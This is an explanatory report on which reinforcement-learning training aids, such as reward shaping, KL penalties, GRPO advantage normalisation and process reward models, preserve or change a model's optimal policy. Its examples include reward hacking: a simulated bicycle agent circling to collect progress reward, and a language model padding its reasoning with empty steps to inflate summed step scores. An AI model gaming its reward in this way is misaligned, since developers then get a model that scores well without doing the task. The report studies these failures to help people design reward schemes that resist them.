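# Which training aids leave a model's final objective unchanged and which alter it

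## What it means for a training aid to leave the objective unchanged

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters to increase some measured quantity, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves or the score a second model gives its answers. The base objective is the quantity the developer says training should maximise. Learning from this objective alone tends to be slow or unstable, so developers almost always add training aids, such as worked examples to imitate, partial credit, bonuses for novelty, penalties for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, or a schedule that puts easy problems before hard ones. Aids are meant to help the model reach the base objective, and some provably do only that. Others change which behaviour scores best, and a few replace the objective with a different one.

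*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a procedure that uses five aids to train a language model to turn operations-research problems into mathematical formulations that a computer can run. Training starts with 1,410 verified demonstrations, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning, the second on a selected subset of the prompts. Failed attempts earn graded rewards based on how usable the outcome was. The update excludes responses whose correctness the system cannot reliably judge, and the learning algorithm rescales each score against the scores of other attempts at the same problem. If the base objective is the fraction of problems the model formulates correctly, does the whole procedure still push towards it?

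To tell whether a training aid leaves the objective unchanged, a developer needs to define exactly what training pushes towards. The usual choice is the optimum, meaning the highest-scoring policy, which training would find if it worked perfectly.

### States, policies and the optimum

In reinforcement learning a system learns from scores on its own behaviour. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out from the beginning. At each step the process is in some state. The system takes an action, receives a reward (a number), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and the return is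 the discounted sum:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step is worth 0.81 at the start. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the objective is the expected return. The optimum is the policy, or set of policies, that maximizes it.

Grand-Clément proves that with finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal from every starting state. The notes also give the simplest reward changes that leave the set of optimal policies unchanged: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant β to every reward. Adding β at every step adds β/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

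That argument assumes a process that never stops, and language generation does stop.

### A language model as a policy

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, translate these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far. The action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, and the policy is the model itself. Nothing random happens between steps, since each new token is added to the end of the text. The response ends when the model produces a special end token. The reward R(x, y), for response y to prompt x, arrives at that point, and the reward at every earlier step is zero. Every response ends because developers cap its length, so Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set γ = 1, which removes discounting.

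Adding a constant reward per token changes the optimum when responses can vary in length. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token adds 0.01, a correct answer of 10 tokens earns 1.10 and a wrong one of 200 tokens earns 2.00. The best response is now the longest correct one the cap allows, and on a prompt where the model cannot find the answer, it earns the most by writing until it reaches the cap. The same constant preserves the optimum when all responses have the same length, so every result about an aid must be stated with its conditions.

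This report refers to three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward and raises the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), the model's log-probabilities for example responses that the developer supplies. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score responses so that the first one wins with probability σ(score₁ − score₂), where σ is the logistic function. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The language model then trains on those scores. Where an automatic checker exists, as for many mathematics and programming problems, developers can skip the reward model and give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a prompt is then its pass rate, the probability that the model answers it correctly.

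Pipelines run these methods in sequence. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on its own best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

A common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and gives response i the advantage

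Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In a group of four responses with one correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token gets its response's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. When all four responses are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

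Subtracting the mean reward leaves the objective unchanged, as Han and Hu prove. For any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled response, the extra term in the expected gradient is b times Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x), summed over all responses y. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. The group mean does depend on the sampled response, because it includes that response's own reward, but this only multiplies the whole gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of size G. Dividing by the standard deviation does alter the objective, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

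### Five places where an aid can act

Some training aids change the reward. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes the basic case as R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the added shaping term. The system trains on the sum, but the developer still judges it by R alone. Other examples are the graded failures in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* and the length penalty in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe. The penalty lowers the score of an over-long response only when that score is positive.

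An aid can also be an extra term in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser differentiates. The most common such term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues point out that older pipelines subtract this penalty from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO includes it as a separate term in the objective. The penalty plays the same role in both, so a term's place in the code doesn't reliably show what it does.

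Selecting prompts, or repeating some more often than others, changes the data distribution. Dropping responses that a checker cannot judge changes the distribution of sampled answers. Demonstrations used only as a warm-up change the starting point but are not part of the reinforcement learning objective, so they cannot alter which policy is best, though they may well alter which policy training finds. The remaining aids, including baselines, rescaled advantages and clipping, change the update rule. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction (often 20%) from one batch of samples to the next.

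Where an aid acts matters mostly because a proof for one place does not carry over to another. According to Bahrpeyma, the classic shaping guarantees cover only rewards added to R. A method that replaces R with a learned substitute, or acts on the gradient, needs its own proof.

### Four verdicts

If a prompt has two possible responses, a right one that scores 1 and a wrong one that scores 0, the optimum under the base objective is to always give the right one. The table shows how different aids affect this optimum.

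| Verdict | Effect on the optimum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves | The set of optimal policies stays exactly as it was | Add 5 to both scores |
| Preserves in the limit | The aid's influence fades to zero, and the base optimum is again the target | Pay the wrong answer a bonus of 2/t at training step t; from step 3 on, the right answer scores best again |
| Biases | The optimum shifts by an amount that depends on the aid's strength | Add a KL penalty towards a reference policy split evenly between the answers; the best policy is right 73% of the time at strength 1 and 99.995% at strength 0.1 |
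| Replaces | The best policy can be arbitrarily bad on the base objective | Pay the wrong answer a permanent bonus of 2; the best policy is never right |

A classic example of a training aid replacing the objective is Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 bicycle simulation, which Bahrpeyma retells. The system was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Shaping rewards built from the differences of a potential, a number assigned to each state, provably prevent this. Many novelty bonuses shrink as states become familiar and are meant to preserve the original optimum in the limit. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the weight on one part of the reward falls linearly over training; an aid on such a schedule preserves the optimum in the limit only if its weight ends at zero. The strength of an aid also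 varies in practice. The KL coefficient differed fortyfold between two GRPO runs: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026).

The first verdict, "preserving", is strict because it requires every response that was optimal to remain optimal. Suppose two responses are both correct, one short and one long, and the developer adds a tiny length penalty. The model can still score 1 on the base objective, but the long response is no longer optimal, so the penalty does not count as preserving. This strictness is useful because such a penalty may determine which response is optimal in exactly the cases where the base objective scores them equally.

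Whether an aid preserves the optimum depends on its strength, its schedule and the set of policies the model can represent. If the permanent bonus in the table were 0.5 instead of 2, for example, the right answer would still score highest and the optimum would not change.

### The shared optimum

A real base objective averages over thousands of prompts, and many aids only change the weights in that average. Whether this changes the optimum depends on whether a single policy is best on every prompt. If there is such a policy, called a shared optimum, it maximises every term of the sum, so no set of positive weights can move the optimum.

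Kallus (2019) gives the exact statement in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, a paper about choosing treatments from observational data. If the available policies include one that would be optimal with no restrictions, reweighting the cases with any positive weights leaves the best available policies unchanged. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reach a matching result for language models. They show that several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of the pass rate, such as its logarithm, instead of the pass rate itself. If a model can put all its probability on correct answers for every prompt, the choice of function doesn't change the optimum.

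Take the expressiveness away and the choice starts to bite. Say a model has to settle for one of two policies on a pair of prompts:

- Policy A has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3.
- Policy B has pass rates of 0.5 and 0.6.

If policy A scores 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, and policy B scores 0.5 and 0.6, A has the higher plain average, 0.60 to 0.55. If the second prompt gets three times the weight of the first, B leads 0.575 to 0.45. B also leads if the weights are equal but the logarithms of the scores are averaged, since 0.5 × 0.6 is more than 0.9 × 0.3. A weight of zero is a problem even for an ideal model, because a policy that fails completely on the discarded prompt ties with an otherwise equal policy that solves it.

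Graded failure rewards are subject to the same condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct formulation earns 1, one that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.3, and one that crashes earns 0. A model that can solve every problem still earns the most by doing so. But suppose a weaker model has only two styles available. The ambitious style is correct in 20% of attempts and crashes in the rest, so it averages 0.2. The cautious style always runs but always gives a wrong answer, so it averages 0.3. Partial credit therefore makes the cautious style optimal for this model, even though that style never solves the problem.

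In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) changed the states from which simulated robots began their practice, and considered whether it was safe to assume a shared optimum. They argue that the change is harmless when each state has its own table entry, because learning about one state then never affects another. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so becoming more accurate in one state can make it less accurate in others. Tavakoli and colleagues thought the assumption was often reasonable for large networks on fairly simple problems, but conceded that it can't be guaranteed. For language models, the assumption looks safest on problem sets the model can nearly master and weakest on hard, mixed ones, where developers also rely most on aids. More capacity doesn't help when two parts of an objective conflict over the same response. If the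 fullest answer is not the shortest, rewards for completeness and brevity have no shared optimum, and their relative weights determine which answer is best.

### Base objective and intended goal

All four verdicts are relative to the base objective. This may differ from the intended goal, which is what the developer actually wants, because a checker or a reward model captures that goal imperfectly. An aid that moves training away from the base objective can therefore bring it closer to the intended goal.

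*SanSi* (2026) describes a change to the reward that alters the best policy. Its model assigns probabilities to a set of options, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is largest when all the probability sits on one option. If one option is right 70% of the time and another 30%, the best policy under that reward assigns 100% to the first. The developers subtract the model's stated probability from the reward, and the expected update then follows the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the target ones. The best policy now assigns 70% to the first option. This lowers the average original reward from 0.70 to 0.58, a loss that a developer who wants usable confidence estimates would gladly accept.

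The KL penalty raises the same issue on a larger scale. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the standard remedy for over-optimising a reward model, that is, pushing its score so high that the score stops tracking quality. By the definitions above, the penalty biases the optimum, and here the developer wants that bias. It would be more accurate to include such a term in the base objective than to call it an aid. A rough test is to ask whether the developer would keep the term if compute were unlimited and training perfectly stable. The developer could usually drop a warm start on demonstrations under those conditions, but would still need a penalty that guards against a faulty reward model.

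## Reward shaping built from a potential function

In the bicycle simulation from the previous section, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded the agent (the system that acts and learns) for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it gained net reward on every lap. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of the circles, which had a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

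The natural repair is to take the reward back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how much to take back. Given a potential Φ, every move from a state s to a state s′ pays, on top of the original reward R,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that the optimal policies under R + F are exactly the optimal policies under R. Any bounded function of the state will do as a potential, so even one that is a terrible guide to the task leaves the optimum where it was.

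### Why the payments cancel

Over the first three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. After N moves only two terms remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the process never stops, γᴺ shrinks to zero and the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

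This also proves that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return without shaping also falls 0.1 short with it. This is reassuring because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

### A loop between two states

Suppose an agent starts at A and can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or enter the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9, while looping between A and B forever has a return of 0.

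A developer now adds a bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at B, to encourage the first step. Finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Looping collects 0.5 on every second move, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the best policy never finishes.

The developer can give the same hint through a potential, with Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 at A and at the goal. The agent then receives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for arriving at B and loses 0.5 for leaving it, whichever way it goes. Finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, and each lap is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Both values are the same as in the unshaped task.

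| Reward scheme | Go to the goal | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for each arrival at B | 1.4 | 2.63 |
| Potential, Φ(B) = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Potential difference without γ, Φ(B) = 5 | 1.4 | 2.63 |

The last row shows a coding mistake. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the γ in the shaping formula must equal the agent's discount factor. If the developer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward while the agent discounts at 0.9, each arrival at B adds an extra 0.1 × Φ(B). With Φ(B) = 5, that is 0.5 per arrival, which brings back the original loop.

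Bahrpeyma points out that single moves and even whole cycles can earn shaping reward, correcting an explanation of the theorem that people sometimes give, that a cycle earns none. If Φ(B) = −0.5 in the example and the agent starts at B, a lap through A and back earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095. Repeating the lap forever earns a discounted total of 0.095/(1 − 0.81) = 0.5. Entering the goal also earns 0.5 in shaping reward, in a single step, so the agent gains nothing by circling first.

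### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. If a shaping reward does not have the potential form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the optimum. It may still be harmless in many others. (The positive rescaling of all rewards described earlier is the one exception.)

In the loop example, whether the bonus changes the best policy depends on the goal reward. With a bonus of 0.2 instead of 0.5 for reaching B, paid on every arrival and never taken back, finishing is worth 1.10 and looping 1.05, so the best policy still goes to the goal. With the same 0.2 bonus but half the goal reward, 0.5, finishing drops to 0.65 while looping stays at 1.05, so the best policy is to loop. With a goal reward of 1, looping becomes better once the bonus exceeds about 0.21.

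Unlike potential-based shaping, other forms of shaping require an argument that they preserve the optimal policies in the particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in each task. Potential-based shaping is so popular because in most training projects nobody knows the transition probabilities and attainable rewards well enough to work out that set.

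### The potential must be zero where an episode ends

The cancellation left a term γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanished because the process ran forever. If an episode instead stops after N moves, the term remains, and its value depends on the final state s_N.

Suppose the agent in the example can also step from B into a dead end that ends the episode and has no reward of its own, and the developer has mistakenly given this dead end a potential of 2. Stepping into it from B earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, while entering the goal earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The agent therefore earns more by choosing the dead end, even though the shaping reward has the approved form.

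*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the exit with no reward for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. An earlier fix set the shaping reward on the final move to zero. Grześ shows that this only moves the problem one step earlier, because the states just before the exits can differ in potential in the same way.

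The potential itself must be zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last move subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. In the example, the dead end now earns −0.5 from B and the goal still earns 0.5. The rule also applies to time limits. If training cuts an episode off in an ordinary state, that state's potential must be zero for that episode, although it can keep its usual value in episodes that pass through it. Grześ traces the confusion partly to the original paper, where Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward to be zero in goal states but did not discuss the potential of those states.

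This condition always matters for language models, because every response ends. The reward of 0.01 per token in the previous section favoured a long wrong answer over a short correct one because it broke this condition. With γ = 1, that reward is a potential difference, where the potential is 0.01 times the number of tokens so far, but the potential is not set to zero at the end. Subtracting the accumulated sum at the final token would return the two answers' scores to 0 and 1. The same condition applies to potentials that score partial reasoning, which the next section covers.

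### A potential works like a first guess

Why should a hint that can be completely wrong do no lasting damage? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found an explanation in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the algorithm adjusts the entry by a fraction α of its error:

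Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. In the two-state example, the first move to B produces an error of 0.45 for both. The shaped learner's error comes from the shaping reward, and the unshaped learner's comes from its entry for B, which starts at 0.5 and is multiplied by 0.9. On entering the goal, both have an error of 0.5.

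The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also behave identically if they choose actions only by comparing the entries for that state. This includes learners that always pick the action with the highest entry and learners that pick it most of the time and a random action otherwise.

On this view, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is, which training overwrites. Klassen observes that if this guess equals each state's true value under the best policy, all the optimal values in the shaped task become zero and learning is easy. In the example, that means Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1. Every correct move then gives a reward of 0 and turning back gives an immediate reward of −0.19, so the agent needs to consider only the next reward.

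The true values are unknown before training, but a rough estimate can be easy to compute. Klassen describes a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, going in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. Eight squares from the goal, the potential is −10, which is a fair estimate of the total reward from there to the goal.

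A bad guess, however, can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep the search time polynomial, because trying an action lowers its estimated value and the agent then tries others. Both potentials preserve the optimum, but the one that is too low may make it unreachable in practice.

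The equivalence between shaping and starting from different values holds in fewer cases than the theorem that shaping preserves the optimum. Wiewiora proved the equivalence for tables of values and extended it to several related algorithms. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks, where changing one estimate disturbs others, or for policies that respond to the absolute size of the values. GRPO keeps no table of values, so a language-model developer using it can rely on the theorem but not on the equivalence.

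### Potentials that change during training

Developers often don't have a good potential at the start and would like to improve it as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that they can, provided each state's potential is taken at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is when the agent arrived at s and t′ is when it arrived at s′. Each payment for arriving still has a matching charge for leaving, so the sum is still −Φ(s₀, t₀) in a process that never stops. The potential does not even have to settle down. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

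When a potential changes over time, the effect of shaping depends on when each value is read. Suppose the potential of B is 0.5 whenever the agent arrives, drops to 0.2 while it is there, and recovers while it is away. A bonus for unfamiliar states could behave like this if familiarity fades. If the code subtracts the value B had on arrival, the agent receives 0.45 on arriving and loses 0.5 on leaving, as before. If the code subtracts the latest value instead, the agent loses only 0.2 on leaving. Each lap then earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and looping forever is worth 1.42. Finishing is worth only 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.17, so the agent again loops instead of finishing.

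Stored experience creates a similar problem. Many algorithms keep old moves in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update the shaping rewards in that buffer. Updating the arrival potential but keeping the old departure potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current potential gives ordinary fixed shaping at that moment, but the values the agent is trying to learn change whenever the potential does.

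Bahrpeyma cautions that what the guarantee covers depends on the potential's inputs. If the potential depends only on time, it is enough to treat time as part of the state. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored data, the proof applies to a much larger process whose state includes them, and the result does not automatically extend to the original environment.

Devlin and Kudenko show that a changing potential also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence, because no starting table can account for later changes. The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

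Because the potential can change, other aids are easier to modify so that they leave the final objective unchanged. For example, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts novelty bonuses into potential form. A more ambitious attempt to convert any advice into this form failed.

### Advice about actions, and a proof that failed

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states. Someone teaching an agent to balance a pole on a cart might say "push the cart the way the pole is leaning". In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into potentials automatically, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They presented the method as leaving the optimal policy unchanged.

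Their method uses potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Let R† be the advice, written as a reward for recommended actions. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second set of values Φ(s, a), with the advice turned negative, so that Φ(s, a) is on average −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′). Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

The left side of the equation is a potential difference, and the right side is the advice. The agent appears to receive exactly the reward the adviser wanted, in a form that cannot change which policy is optimal.

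When the potential depends on the action, the offset it leaves in the agent's values differs between actions. To recover the original optimum, the agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the offset was Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start, so the agent doesn't need to add anything back if every potential starts at zero.

Their experiments seemed to support this. On a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, they advised the agent to move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time as it discovered a cycle that kept giving it the bonus. The agent using the new method learned faster than one with no advice. On the pole-balancing task, the method beat every alternative they tried.

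Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. Harutyunyan, the original paper's first author, was one of them. The offset equals Φ₀ only for the first state and action of the agent's lifetime. At any later time t, it equals the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero. The original experiments did not reveal the error because they used only helpful advice.

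Once the potential has settled, −Φ(s, a) is the total discounted advice the agent can expect to collect after taking action a. An agent that skips the correction therefore ranks actions by the original return plus the advice, just as it would with a plain bonus. The converse theorem already gave reason to suspect a problem, since no method can deliver an arbitrary reward in full and also preserve the optimum in every environment.

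Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method with bad advice. On a 2 × 2 grid with a goal worth 1 and γ = 0.3, they gave the agent advice worth 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent without advice learned the shortest route, but the agent using the 2015 method did not, even with extra exploration at the start. This is consistent with the arithmetic of reward plus advice, since repeatedly stepping away from the goal and coming back is worth 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10 in advice, slightly more than the 1 for entering the goal.

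They then added the missing correction, and the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than an agent given no advice. The potential had grown more negative since the agent received its shaping rewards, so adding back the latest value over-corrected and discouraged the actions the adviser had recommended.

Their eventual solution, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, gives up on hiding advice in the reward. The agent learns its main values Q from the original reward alone and keeps the advice values Φ separately. When it acts, it picks the action with the highest

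Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Φ stores the negative of the advice, so subtracting it favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent chooses actions using Q alone. This aid preserves the optimum in the limit if training continues after ξ reaches zero.

On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues' method found the optimal route with bad advice. Good advice sped up learning there and on both of the 2015 tasks. One weakness is the choice of C. The researchers tried several values and kept the best, which on the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. A developer who knew in advance whether the advice was good would hardly need the safeguard. Still, a poor choice of C slows learning without changing the final objective, which the 2015 method could not guarantee.

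### Potentials from language and vision-language models

A potential can be wrong without changing which policy is optimal, so it is sensible to use an unreliable source of judgement there. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took their potential from small open vision-language models, which read both images and text. Simulated robot arms had to open windows, press buttons or flip switches, and the original reward was 1 for each time step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. During training, the vision-language model received pairs of camera images with a one-line description of the goal and picked the image closer to the goal.

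Müller and Kudenko trained a scoring model on these answers, in the same way that developers train a reward model on human preferences. They mapped its score to a range of 0 to 0.9 and used the result as the potential, which they set to zero at terminal states. The 0.9 ceiling is meant to help the agent learn. If Φ(B) were 3 in the two-state example, entering the goal would still be optimal, but the agent would receive a reward of 1 − 3 = −2 the first time it did so, which would initially discourage the right action. Whenever the scoring model changed, they recomputed the shaping rewards in the stored experience with the new version.

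The labels were often wrong. Accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model preferred the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Shaping with these labels still sped up learning over the original reward on every task, though only slightly on the two where accuracy was no better than chance.

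RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, also learns a score from a vision-language model's preferences but uses it directly as a reward. For comparison, Müller and Kudenko added that score to the original reward. It helped about as much as the potential on two tasks. On three others it interfered with learning a good policy, because errors in the labels permanently changed what the policy was rewarded for. On the button-pressing task, a dense reward written by people with access to the exact positions of all the objects also led to a worse policy than the potential did.

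They also replaced the vision-language model with a program whose accuracy they could set. On a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting, more accurate labels generally led to faster learning. When every label was wrong, the potential steered the agent away from the door and slowed early learning, but the agent still learned to open it. These runs eventually did better than those with no shaping, perhaps because being pushed in any direction made the agent explore more. On the harder kitchen tasks, learning was slower and less reliable even with the better labels. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that a neural network will learn that policy in the time available.

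Potentials can also come from models that handle only text. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2025 method that builds one from a language model's knowledge of the task, but a person has to translate the environment's states and actions into words. Other researchers have added language-model preferences directly as a reward, without using a potential. Those methods have no protection against wrong preferences, so the developer has to check the model's judgement on each task.

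## Step-by-step rewards in language-model training

When a language model writes forty lines of reasoning and gets the answer wrong, an automatic checker returns a single 0. That score doesn't show whether the mistake came in line 3 or line 38, so training lowers the probability of every line, including the correct ones. A process reward model is a second model that scores each reasoning step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the score as the estimated probability that a step is correct, given the prompt and everything written so far.

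People can label each step of a solution right or wrong, but this is expensive, and sampling is cheaper. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. Both kinds of label contain errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained on plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Shaping from a potential seems a natural protection because it tolerates bad hints, but for text this depends entirely on how the shaping handles the end of the response.

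### The equal-total rule

The rule for a safe step reward is simple when γ = 1, as is usual for text. A model can reach each partial response in only one way, so the possible responses to a prompt form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the leaves.

Partial responses form a tree, so any step reward can be written as a difference of potentials. Let Φ(s) be the sum of the step rewards earned on the way to the partial response s, with Φ = 0 at the prompt. The reward for the next step is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Even a bonus for every emoji has this form, so the form alone does not guarantee that the final objective is unchanged. That depends on the potential at each complete response y, which is the total reward F(y) that the aid adds to y.

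If F(y) is the same number c for every complete response to a prompt, every policy's expected reward on that prompt changes by c, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant can differ between prompts because the model doesn't choose its prompts. This result doesn't depend on a shared optimum and holds for a model of any capacity.

If F(y₁) exceeds F(y₂) by d, a base reward can score y₂ above y₁ by d/2 and every other response far below both. Adding the aid then changes the best response from y₂ to y₁. So unless the totals are equal, the aid changes which response is best for some base reward.

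A weaker guarantee can hold when the base reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the total added reward for any two responses to the same prompt always differs by less than 1, every right response still scores higher than every wrong one. The added reward still changes the optimum because it favours some right responses over others, and training a model of limited capacity may sacrifice some accuracy for more added reward.

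Adding up raw step scores fails both tests. A right answer in three steps scored 0.8 each earns 2.4, plus 1 for being correct, for a total of 3.4, while a wrong answer in ten steps scored 0.6 each earns 6.0. Adding more steps raises the total without limit, so this aid replaces the objective. Giving a bonus only once, for reaching a milestone, stops the accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which trajectories score best.

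Giving rewards for changes in the score removes the incentive for padding, because the rewards add up to the last score minus the score of the bare prompt, regardless of the number of steps. Responses can still have different totals because their last scores can differ. The totals are equal only if the potential drops to zero when the response ends.

### What summed scores did in training

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus a process score for each step. Before training, it solved 24.9% of the competition problems in the MATH test set. Training with only the correct-answer reward raised this to 30.6%. Training with both rewards left accuracy at 11.2% after one pass through the data.

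The model had learned to pad its responses with extra steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later produced single-word steps such as "nothing", which scored 0.13. The reward model correctly gave the emptiest steps low scores, but the scores were summed, so every positive score still raised the total, which reached 146.42. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes the same behaviour with a scorer that checks whether each sentence is faithful to a source text. In that case, the model wrote accurate sentences that added no information.

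Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps cannot add reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score and ignores the last step's score, so the total equals the first step's score. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The best result was less than a percentage point above rewarding only right answers, so the remedies mainly kept the step rewards from doing harm.

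Neither Delta nor Clip makes the step rewards add up to the same total for every response. Under Delta, a response earns more if the reward model scores its first step highly. This bonus is at most 1, while a correct answer earns 5, so correct responses still earn more than wrong ones. Clip doesn't guarantee this, because a long correct solution with many poorly scored steps can lose more than 5.

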